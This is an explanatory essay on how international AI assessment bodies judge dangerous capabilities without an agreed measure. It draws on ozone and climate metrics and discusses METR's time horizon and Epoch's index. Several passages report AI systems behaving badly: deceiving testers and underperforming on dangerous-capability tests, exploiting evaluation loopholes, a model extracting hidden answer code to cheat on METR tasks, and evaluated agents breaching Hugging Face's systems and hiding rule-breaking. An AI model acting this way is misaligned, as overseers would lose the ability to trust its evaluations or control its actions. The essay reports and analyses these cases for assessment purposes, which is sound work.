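# How scientific assessment bodies reach agreement on AI risk when dangerous capabilities have no agreed measure

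## What an assessment body does and what it lacks for AI

An assessment body is a group of experts with a mandate to judge what existing research shows and report it to decision-makers. For decades, governments have relied on such bodies for subjects where the research is extensive and scattered and errors are politically damaging, most famously climate change. Since 2023 they have backed two international efforts of this kind on artificial intelligence (AI). Both have to report on dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with weapons, attacking computer networks or escaping human control. No test of dangerous capability is accepted by all the experts involved, so they have to reach findings that governments can use without one.

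Most people's model of an assessment body is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded in 1988. The IPCC reviews the published literature in large reports several years apart and does no new research of its own. Governments approve the summaries.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, after which the UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), drew on more than 100 experts, including people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

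The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and its remit excludes military uses. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's *Preliminary Report* appeared in July 2026, and the next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

Assessment bodies judge what existing results, many of which conflict, add up to, while researchers produce new ones. They can tell a regulator what the evidence suggests about a product, but they can't order a company to withdraw it as a regulator can. The General Assembly asked its panel to be "policy-relevant" without prescribing policy, and the UK government similarly describes the International AI Safety Report as a summary of evidence that recommends no specific policies.

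An assessment body also differs from a survey of opinion, though both collect the views of experts. Survey respondents don't have to give reasons for their beliefs, while members of an assessment body have to argue from evidence that others can check and take joint responsibility for a common text. They aim for consensus, a statement that the members accept as their joint finding, which is weaker than unanimity. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) claimed "broad consensus" for its preliminary report and added that it expected no member to endorse every point.

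A joint finding also needs an audience that trusts it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones. Institutions that fail to balance these needs, he says, lose their authority. An agreed measure would ease that tension, because a sceptical government could check the number for itself. Without one, governments have to rely much more on trust in the experts' judgement.

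### Four things to agree on

Experts who disagree about AI risk may be disagreeing about what to measure, what the measurement shows, what harm follows, or what to do.

Deciding what to measure means choosing among kinds of test. A capability evaluation is any test of what an AI system can do, including exam questions, simulated attacks and trials with human users. A benchmark is one kind of evaluation, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. Experts may have good reasons to prefer one kind of test to another, including cost and the risk of running a realistic test of something harmful.

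Once an assessment body has a test score, it has to decide what the score shows. The central idea is validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. Validity depends on both the score and the conclusion, so a test can be valid for one purpose and poor for another. A written driving exam is decent evidence that someone knows the road signs but much weaker evidence that they can drive on ice.

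The harm an AI system could cause depends on facts outside the system, such as who would want to misuse it, what else they lack, and how good the defences are. Deciding what to do also involves costs and values, and assessors normally leave that decision to governments.

GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level science questions, including some on biology. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that the best models answered around 95% of them correctly by the spring of 2026, up from 36% in 2023. Two experts could agree that the questions are a fair test of scientific reasoning and that the models really can answer them, yet disagree about how much the danger of misuse has grown. One might conclude that it has grown a lot, because expert knowledge was the main thing a malicious amateur lacked. The other might conclude that it has grown only a little, because the questions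 leave out factors such as practical laboratory skill, access to materials and the chance of getting caught.

Making progress would require an estimate of uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than with the other tools they have. Suppose that 10% of novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine, and 12% complete it with the model as well. The uplift is two percentage points. If the second figure were 60%, the uplift would be 50 points. The model's exam score would be 95% in both cases. Even a good uplift estimate would not be enough to determine the expected harm, which also depends on how many people try and how much damage a success would do.

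The UN panel's members wrote that studies show AI progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the actual extent of the risk remains "poorly understood". They listed this risk among the subjects on which they could not yet draw confident conclusions.

Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards after tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. So people can sometimes agree on an action while still disputing the size of the harm, as long as they agree that the possibility is serious enough to guard against.

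Some evidence from another field suggests that the dispute over consequences would continue even with better measurement. The UN panel cites a large exercise in which economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) estimated what AI would add to productivity growth in the United States. They also gave estimates under set scenarios of AI progress. The vast majority of the disagreement was within the scenarios, and experts who assumed the same pace of progress still differed over how labour markets would absorb it. This result may not carry over from productivity to risks such as pandemics, but it is a reason to expect less from even a perfect capability test in helping a divided panel agree.

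### Many benchmarks, no measure of danger

AI has many benchmarks, but assessors accept none of them as a measure of how much danger a system adds.

Few assessors would deny that AI models can do much more than they could two years earlier, and existing benchmarks measure some of that progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

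However, the danger a system adds is the difference between the harm that occurs with it and the harm that would have occurred without it. A benchmark score describes only the system and doesn't account for what people could already do by other means, or for defenders.

Computer security shows how much defenders matter. On CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce known software flaws, the best systems went from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. In roughly the same period, Mozilla's use of advanced models helped to raise the number of security fixes in its Firefox browser from 20 to 30 a month to 423 in April 2026. The UN panel, which gives both sets of figures, points out that the ability to find flaws helps attackers and defenders alike. Whether it makes the world more or less safe depends on who gets it first and how quickly users install the fixes, neither of which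 CyberGym measures.

Evaluations before deployment do not always predict real-world behaviour, according to *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, CADE's summary of that report. The UN panel therefore concludes that evaluators should test the deployed system, with its tools, environment and users, rather than the model alone. This makes the test more valid but probably makes results harder to compare, because the same model can be part of very different products.

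Without a common measure, developers have set their own thresholds. A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer or government has said it will act, for instance by adding safeguards or holding back a release. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how the companies plan to manage risks as their models improve. Some leading developers have already restricted models that exceeded their internal thresholds. But the UN panel notes that developers define these thresholds themselves, without standardised evaluation or external verification. Two companies could therefore each truthfully report that a model falls below the threshold and mean different things by it.

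### Six obstacles to measurement

In Section 2.1 of its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists six reasons why AI is hard to measure, starting with limited access to information. Developers hold most of the information about their systems and largely design the safety evaluations. Some disclosures are mandatory, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent third parties assess rigorously.

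Two more obstacles are memorisation and saturation. A model may have memorised published answers during training, in which case its score is weak evidence of how it would perform on similar questions. Once the leading models all score close to full marks, a benchmark can no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Evaluators respond by keeping questions private and writing harder ones. But outsiders cannot easily check a private test, which makes the problem of access worse, and hard tests are expensive to build and soon need replacing.

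The next two have no close parallel in climate science, where an ice core does not change because someone is studying it. Models can deceive, which the panel defines as systematically misleading humans or other agents about their knowledge, plans or capabilities. They may also be able to tell when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model with both abilities could temporarily underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities, whether or not a human told it to. Bengio and colleagues add that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.

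This makes a model's success on a test stronger evidence than its failure. A model that succeeds at a task whose answer it cannot have memorised has the ability, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have it without the testers managing to bring it out. An assessment body therefore needs stronger evidence to reassure governments than to warn them.

The last obstacle on the list is the spread of AI agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks without direct human oversight. Methods for testing how independently an agent can act and how it affects its surroundings are underdeveloped. Interacting agents can also miscoordinate, come into conflict or collude, and evaluators will not see these problems if they test each agent alone.

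The panel describes ways forward, including tests in changing environments, methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, and monitoring after release. These are promising but unfinished. Some inspection methods require access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack, and monitoring after release works poorly for models that anyone can download and run privately.

### The evidence dilemma

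Better tests may come, but governments are already making decisions about AI. The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting before the evidence is clear and waiting until it may be too late. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers who act too early can entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. Other fields face a version of this dilemma, but it is more acute for AI because the systems change faster than researchers can study them. A careful study may describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

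Even an actual incident gives an assessment body only limited help. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the first thematic brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reviews the case and draws two lessons. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are falling behind capabilities. The more serious one is that current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, break safety rules they have understood, and hide that they have done so. The panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen next. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems would stay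 controllable.

At a press event that month, Bengio made the same distinction between what scientists know about AI risks and what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, where experts still disagree, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Most of what governments want to know is in the second category.

There are five main views of how an assessment body should proceed when dangerous capabilities have no agreed measure. The first is that its members should agree on a measure before doing anything else, because until then they cannot tell whether they disagree about the facts or about how to measure them. The second, held by advocates of expert elicitation, is that the body should accept that no such measure is coming soon, ask experts for probabilities and combine them by a set rule. The third is the IPCC's approach, which is to write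 a long report, put it through outside review, and use fixed terms such as "likely" or "high confidence" to show how sure its authors are of each finding. The fourth is that the body should publish the disagreement, with the reasons on each side, rather than negotiate wording that hides it. The fifth is that the body can grade the strength of the evidence, as agencies that classify cancer hazards do, and leave governments or developers to tie actions to thresholds in advance, so that they can act before experts agree on how much harm to expect.

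## The case for agreeing on a common measure first

The main argument for an assessment body to settle on a measure before anything else is that experts who share a unit can compare their results, look for the reason they differ and narrow the gap. Without a shared unit, they may not even discover what they disagree about, because one is talking about how capable an AI system is and another about how much harm it will do.

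The best evidence for this view comes from atmospheric science, where researchers three times agreed on a measure while they were still arguing about the size of the problem. They agreed on how to compare gases that damage the ozone layer, how to compare gases that warm the planet, and how to express the planet's response to carbon dioxide.

### Ozone depletion potential

In the 1980s governments negotiated limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, and on halons, used in fire extinguishers. These gases destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, some far more per kilogram than others. A limit on total tonnage would have treated the most and least destructive gases alike.

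The atmospheric scientist Donald Wuebbles suggested a way round this in 1983. The ozone depletion potential (ODP) of a gas is a ratio:

ODP = ozone loss from 1 kg of the gas ÷ ozone loss from 1 kg of CFC-11

CFC-11 therefore has an ODP of exactly 1. Suppose a country produces 10 tonnes of a gas with an ODP of 0.05 and 1 tonne of CFC-11. The first gas counts as 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 weighted tonnes and the CFC-11 as 1, for a total of 1.5. CFC-11 accounts for an eleventh of the mass but two thirds of the expected damage.

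The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, used this arithmetic to define what each country had to limit. Under the treaty's original calculation rule, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes as *Article 3*, a country multiplies its production of each gas by the gas's ODP and adds up the results within each group of gases. Its consumption is its production plus imports minus exports. The annexes in *The Montreal Protocol* (2019) give CFC-113 an ODP of 0.8 and halon-1301 an ODP of 10. A country could therefore replace 1 tonne of CFC-11 with 1.25 tonnes of CFC-113 without changing its total. Negotiators could agree on the overall limit and let each country decide which gases in a group to cut first.

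A unit helps little if experts feed different assumptions into their models, a problem the ozone negotiators also had. European and American delegates left a session in Vienna with quite different predictions of ozone loss. According to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), the agency's head, Mostafa Tolba, worried that governments would use the scientific debate as an excuse for doing nothing. The United States had supplied an analysis from a single model, and the other delegations could not judge its reliability because nobody had run other models on the same scenarios.

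In April 1987, UNEP brought modellers together in Würzburg, West Germany, to compare five models on a standard set of scenarios for controlling CFCs. In one scenario, most developed countries froze their use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 while other gases kept growing. The more detailed models predicted ozone losses of between 6.1% and 10.2% by 2050, according to UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments* (1987). The modellers warned that this agreement did not prove the models right. The models handled atmospheric chemistry in similar ways, so they could all be wrong in the same direction, and nobody had adequately validated any of them against the real atmosphere. But the comparison did show that most of the remaining uncertainty came from the choice of scenario rather than the choice of model. The scenarios differed, for example, in which gases governments would control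 and how many countries would comply.

Tolba told the negotiators later that month that they could no longer oppose regulation on the ground of scientific dissent. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that by the end of that session, experts from more than 30 nations had agreed in principle to freeze CFC emissions in 1990 at 1986 levels and then cut them by 20%. It's hard to know how much credit the shared model runs deserve. Tolba wanted strict controls, so he had reason to stress the consensus, and the European Community's delegate said the chairman's draft text had greatly helped his side. The runs probably removed an obstacle to agreement rather than producing it on their own.

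It also helped that the measure was a ratio. If a model underestimates the ozone loss from every gas by half, its estimates of total loss will be badly wrong but its ratios will be right. *Ozone Depletion and Chlorine Loading Potentials*, an official assessment from the early 1990s by Pyle, Solomon and colleagues, gives this as the reason to expect models to calculate ODPs more reliably than absolute ozone loss. This mattered because the models of the time still could not reproduce in detail the large losses that scientists had observed, especially near the poles.

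Expressing a gas's ozone damage as a ratio to that of CFC-11 does not cancel errors that affect one gas more than the other. When Pyle and colleagues estimated ozone depletion potentials (ODPs) partly from observations, the figure for HCFC-22, a substitute for CFCs, was 20% to 80% above the range from the models. They also pointed out that the standard ODP counts damage over a gas's whole life in the atmosphere. Over the following decade, some gases would do two to five times as much damage relative to CFC-11 as their standard ODPs implied. Even this measure therefore depends on a choice of time period as well as on chemistry.

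### Global warming potential and its critics

That decision is much more contentious for greenhouse gases. The global warming potential (GWP) of a gas compares its warming effect with that of carbon dioxide over a chosen period of H years:

GWP(H) = ∫₀ᴴ F_gas(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ F_CO₂(t) dt

Here F(t) is the extra heating from 1 kg of a gas, t years after its release. The integrals add up this heating from release until year H. The result measures trapped energy, which is related to but different from temperature.

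Methane shows why the period matters. It traps a lot of heat but lasts only about 12 years in the atmosphere on average, while much of the carbon dioxide stays far longer. A longer period therefore adds little to the heat counted for methane but a lot to the heat counted for carbon dioxide, which lowers methane's GWP. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the IPCC's most recent full assessment of climate science, puts the GWP of methane from fossil fuels at 82.5 over 20 years and 29.8 over 100 years. If a company can afford either to stop a leak of 1 tonne of methane or to avoid 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide, it should stop the leak based on the 20-year figure but avoid the carbon dioxide based on the 100-year figure.

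Neither answer is a scientific mistake. Someone who cares most about warming in the next few decades has reason to prefer the 20-year figure. Öko-Institut, a German environmental research organisation, objects in *Methane Metrics* that the 20-year figure leaves out everything the gases do after year 20, and it considers the 100-year figure better suited to setting priorities.

Other critics would use the global temperature-change potential (GTP), the ratio of the temperature changes that two gases have produced by a particular year. This is closer to what governments care about when they set temperature targets. But calculating temperature change from trapped energy takes another layer of modelling, which adds uncertainty. For fossil methane, the stated uncertainty is about 37% of the value for the 100-year GWP and 46% for the 50-year GTP.

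| Measure | What it compares | Tonnes of CO₂ equal to 1 tonne of fossil methane |
|---|---|---|
| GWP-20 | Energy trapped over 20 years | 82.5 |
| GWP-100 | Energy trapped over 100 years | 29.8 |
| GWP-500 | Energy trapped over 500 years | 10.0 |
| GTP-50 | Temperature change after 50 years | 13.2 |
| GTP-100 | Temperature change after 100 years | 7.5 |

Another, more technical complaint is that the 100-year GWP does not account for how differently steady emissions of methane and carbon dioxide affect warming. A cattle herd of constant size releases new methane each year while the old methane breaks down, so after some decades it adds little further warming, whereas carbon dioxide from a constant source keeps accumulating. According to research that Forster and colleagues cite, the 100-year GWP overstates the temperature effect of constant methane emissions by a factor of three to four, and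 understates the effect of a new methane source by a factor of four to five over its first 20 years. Newer measures avoid the problem by comparing a lasting change in the rate of methane emissions with a one-off release of carbon dioxide. They raise questions of fairness, though, because they count a rich country's long-established herds lightly and a poor country's new ones heavily.

If a plan to limit warming to 2°C gives only its total emissions, measured by 100-year global warming potential (GWP), the resulting temperature could vary by as much as 0.17°C, about a fifth of the warming still to come under such plans.

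The 100-year convention has survived all this without the IPCC's endorsement. Forster and colleagues decline to recommend any measure because, they argue, the right one depends on its purpose. The convention probably survives partly out of habit. The Kyoto Protocol and many national climate pledges already use the 100-year figure, and changing it would mean reopening them. Its critics also disagree about what should replace it. The convention works reasonably well for some purposes, too. Collins and Frame (2021) show in *Emission metrics in WG I* that for a permanent cut in methane it gives similar results to the newer measures after 100 years, although it is worse at tracking the effect on peak warming.

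Critics can also accept the convention because they can recalculate the total using a measure they prefer. The rules under the Paris Agreement call for countries to report the tonnes of each gas separately. If governments had published only the combined total, the choice of 100 years would have been much harder to accept.

### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity describes the planet rather than a gas. Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate climate sensitivity* defines it as the global surface warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide from its pre-industrial level. The usual version, equilibrium climate sensitivity, is the warming once the climate has had time to settle.

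Scientists agreed on a definition of climate sensitivity decades before they could say much about its value. In 1979 a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at 1.5°C to 4.5°C, and the IPCC's 2013 assessment gave the same range. In one sense this was a failure, since the top of the range is three times the bottom, but throughout that period people with very different methods and opinions were estimating the same thing. When one study of ancient climates produced a very high sensitivity, other researchers knew what it was trying to estimate, so they could show that it had not accounted for changes in the Earth's orbit and the slow response of ice sheets.

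A common quantity also let researchers combine different kinds of evidence. Forster and colleagues used studies of physical processes such as cloud formation, temperature records since the 19th century, evidence from ancient climates, and relationships between observable trends and sensitivity across climate models. If cloud studies and the temperature record each independently make a value below 2°C unlikely, together they make it less likely than either does alone. Sherwood and colleagues (2020) had combined evidence in this way with formal statistics, and their work supported an upper limit close to 5°C even without the relationships across models. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C, half as wide as the range it gave in 2013.

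The IPCC narrowed its range for climate sensitivity even though the newest generation of climate models disagreed about sensitivity more than the previous one did. It stopped using the models' own values as a direct source for the range. An assessment body can therefore narrow its joint estimate while individual methods still disagree, provided they all estimate the same quantity.

Long agreement on a range is weaker evidence than it may seem. Lahn, in *Boundary objects*, discusses earlier research that treated climate sensitivity as an unusually stable "boundary object", a concept that scientists and policymakers can both use even if they understand it differently. That stability is useful, but it could also have made later experts reluctant to depart from a familiar number. The exact value may also matter less than the effort spent on it suggests. Derbyshire and Morgan, in *Is seeking certainty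 in climate sensitivity measures counterproductive*, argue for planning around a range of scenarios, and Carbon Brief says that a narrower estimate would not change the need for rapid cuts in emissions. Governments could act on the 1979 range. They needed the measure to give them a common understanding of what the scientists were uncertain about.

### Four conditions for a shareable measure

All three measures use a fixed point of comparison. The two that compare gases use a reference substance, CFC-11 or carbon dioxide, and climate sensitivity uses a doubling of carbon dioxide. This gives every group of researchers the same starting point, and in a ratio it also cancels some shared errors.

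Other experts must also be able to repeat the calculation. The American ozone analysis may have been sound, but it could not settle anything until other groups had run the same scenarios. Repeating a calculation can show whether results differ and where the difference comes from. Collins and Frame break down the change in methane's 100-year GWP between two IPCC assessments step by step, so a sceptic can dispute one step without rejecting the rest. A better calculation of methane's heating effect raised the figure from about 29 to 35, and then corrections for other atmospheric effects and for methane's chemistry and lifetime brought it almost back to 29.

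The third condition is that the measure's designers state any value choice it contains. The "100" in GWP-100 is the number of years the calculation covers, and readers who disagree with that choice can use 20 instead. Stating the period keeps the argument about which period is right separate from the argument about how much heat methane traps, though it does not settle the first.

Finally, people need to know that the measure will change, and when. The treaty lists its ODPs as estimates to be reviewed and revised periodically, and governments later lowered the figure for methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6, according to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. The IPCC updates GWPs in each assessment. A flawed number is easier to accept when people know it is scheduled for revision. Between revisions, the official number has to stay fixed, even if researchers publish better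 ones. Countries need to know which figures count because funding agreements for phasing out HCFCs set their limits in ODP-weighted tonnes, as the fact sheet *ODP values* (2016) notes.

### The missing causal model

The obvious objection is that scientists could calculate a gas's ozone depletion potential (ODP) because physics and chemistry had given them a causal model linking a kilogram of the gas to a quantity of lost ozone. Nobody has a comparable model linking an AI system's test score to a number of deaths or a sum of money stolen. On this view, AI experts who try to agree on a measure first are copying the last step of a process without having taken the earlier ones.

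I think the objection is partly right, but it exaggerates how much the ozone scientists knew.

The Würzburg modellers had no validated model, and later models still failed to reproduce much of the observed ozone loss several years after governments concluded the treaty. West Germany's delegate acknowledged in 1987 that science had not established a strict causal link between CFC emissions and damage to human health. He argued for action anyway, because proof would probably come too late to be useful. The negotiators needed a model good enough to rank the gases, which is much easier than predicting the harm.

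An AI measure might meet a similar standard. Uplift, for example, is like an ODP in that it is a relative measure and would not give governments the expected harm, but evaluators can estimate it without a theory of how many attacks will follow.

The harder problem is that the reference point for an AI measure would drift. A kilogram of CFC-11 has the same properties in every laboratory and every decade, but AI systems may be able to recognise a test, and developers can train them to score well on a particular measure. The other tools that people have also keep improving. An AI measure would therefore need revision far more often than the IPCC revises its GWPs.

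Choosing a measure too early is also risky. The 100-year GWP shows that a convention can outlast well-founded criticism once enough pledges depend on it, and a poor measure of AI danger could become just as hard to remove. But waiting for a good measure has drawbacks too. The ozone negotiators instead adopted a provisional measure and the first limits in the same treaty, and arranged to revise both.

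The ozone negotiators also set separate limits for CFCs and halons. The United States had proposed one combined limit for all the main CFCs and halons, under which a cut of 1 tonne of halon-1301 could have made room for 10 tonnes of CFC-11. The Kyoto Protocol combined greenhouse gases under one limit, and much of the dispute over methane follows from that choice. For AI, the ozone precedent favours measuring biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control separately rather than combining them into a single danger score, since nobody has a defensible way to convert one into another.

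## Candidate measures of dangerous AI capability

Researchers have proposed several measures that an assessment body could adopt for AI, from coding tasks timed against human professionals to laboratory trials with novices. The body can judge each measure by whether other people can repeat it, whether it still separates the best systems from one another, and whether its scores support any inference about harm. The measures that are easiest to repeat tend to be the least directly related to harm, while the most directly related are slow, expensive and hard to interpret.

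### Time horizon

The best-known candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research non-profit, introduced it in 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated that OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes and that the horizons of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

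METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of computer tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The shortest tasks, such as picking out a certain type of file from a list of four, take a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests financial trading strategies, takes about eight hours. AI systems then attempt the same tasks several times each, and software marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

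Models generally do worse on tasks that take people longer. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β is the slope, or how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

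The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6, so each halving of a task's length adds 0.6 to the natural logarithm of the odds of success. That logarithm is 0 at a 50% success rate and about 1.39 at 80%, where the odds are 4 to 1. Reaching 80% therefore takes 1.39 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 2.3 halvings, which divides the 4 hours by about 5 and gives an 80% horizon of about 48 minutes. In real models, 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, according to Kwa and colleagues.

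The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% standard does not address reliability, which he considers the key problem with generative AI. In the example above, the 95% horizon would be only about 8 minutes. Reliability matters a great deal to a company that wants to hand over an employee's work, but less to an attacker who can easily try many times and needs to succeed only once. Still, retrying helps the attacker less than the curve suggests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

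METR publishes its code and data, so outsiders can repeat its analysis, although it keeps some of the tasks private. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted the curves to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both gains are tenfold.

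The human times are also uncertain. METR has no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead. The times also depend on who does the task. In a test by Kwa and colleagues using some of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that individual horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

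The trend is more reliable than any single value for much the same reason that ozone depletion potentials were more reliable than predictions of total ozone loss. If METR overestimates how long its tasks take people, every model's horizon will be too long, and the error largely cancels when METR compares one model with another. The trend is therefore useful for judging how fast AI is improving, but less useful to a government that has to decide about one new model.

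METR is also running out of hard tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also fixed or removed tasks that had confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. In a progress report the following month, METR (2026) described the expanded set as "nearly saturated". For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR little basis for setting an upper limit on its ability. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

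### The dispute over how to score cheating

In June 2026, METR had to decide how to handle OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

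| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

All three rules are defensible. The standard rule counts the attempt as a failure, which makes sense because a model that copies a hidden answer has not shown that it can write the program. But the model might have managed the task without copying, in which case the rule understates its skill. Discarding the attempts avoids this problem but leaves no data for several of the long tasks, so the interval stretches to more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes is a poor way to measure programming, but finding a hidden answer is also an ability, and it may be the more important one for someone worried about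 computer attacks or loss of control.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models at software and research tasks. So even the organisation that invented the measure had to rely on judgement. METR also believes the rate of cheating can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions. Another laboratory could therefore get a different horizon from the same model and nearly the same tasks.

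### From tidy tasks to real work

The time horizon is at best an indirect measure of harm. It covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so it has some bearing on cyberattacks and on whether AI could automate its own development, but almost none on biological weapons.

Even within software, models seem to do worse on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With the slope from the earlier example, a horizon of 11.3 hours would imply success on about three quarters of three-hour tasks. The comparison is loose because the models, the tasks and the methods of estimating human times all differ. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's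 figures to argue that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice because they favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects to the unrealistic tasks and the small, biased sample of human testers in METR's time-horizon benchmark, and finds it hard to identify anything of substance that it shows. This seems too harsh. Kwa and colleagues, who developed the benchmark, scored its tasks for "messiness", using features such as limited resources and changing environments. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. This suggests that the time horizon is a reasonable guide to the direction and rough pace of change, even though it is a poor measure of how much real work a model can do.

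METR has since tried to make its tests more realistic. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is its latest update, published in November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Tasks like this are closer to real research, but other groups will find them harder to repeat because different judges might give different marks.

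### Combined indices and expert scales

Another approach is to combine many benchmarks so that the faults of any one matter less. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index. A simple average would not work, because developers don't test every model on every benchmark, and 60% on a hard test may be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. Epoch instead assumes that a score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

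expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the scores. Suppose one model has a score only on an easy benchmark, another has a score only on a hard one, and a third has scores on both. The third model's results link the two benchmarks, so Epoch can compare the first two models even though they have no test in common.

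This curve has the same shape as METR's, but METR ties difficulty to human time, whereas Epoch infers it from the scores. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, this lets Epoch combine many benchmarks but makes the index harder to interpret. A minister can understand what a four-hour task is, but not what a rise of ten index points means. But the index separates the best systems better, because Epoch can add a harder benchmark when an old one saturates and keep the same scale.

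METR's measure and Epoch's broader index can give different impressions of the same model. In May 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and many people took this as a sign that progress had suddenly sped up. Marcus replied that the model was not far off the existing trend on Epoch's index.

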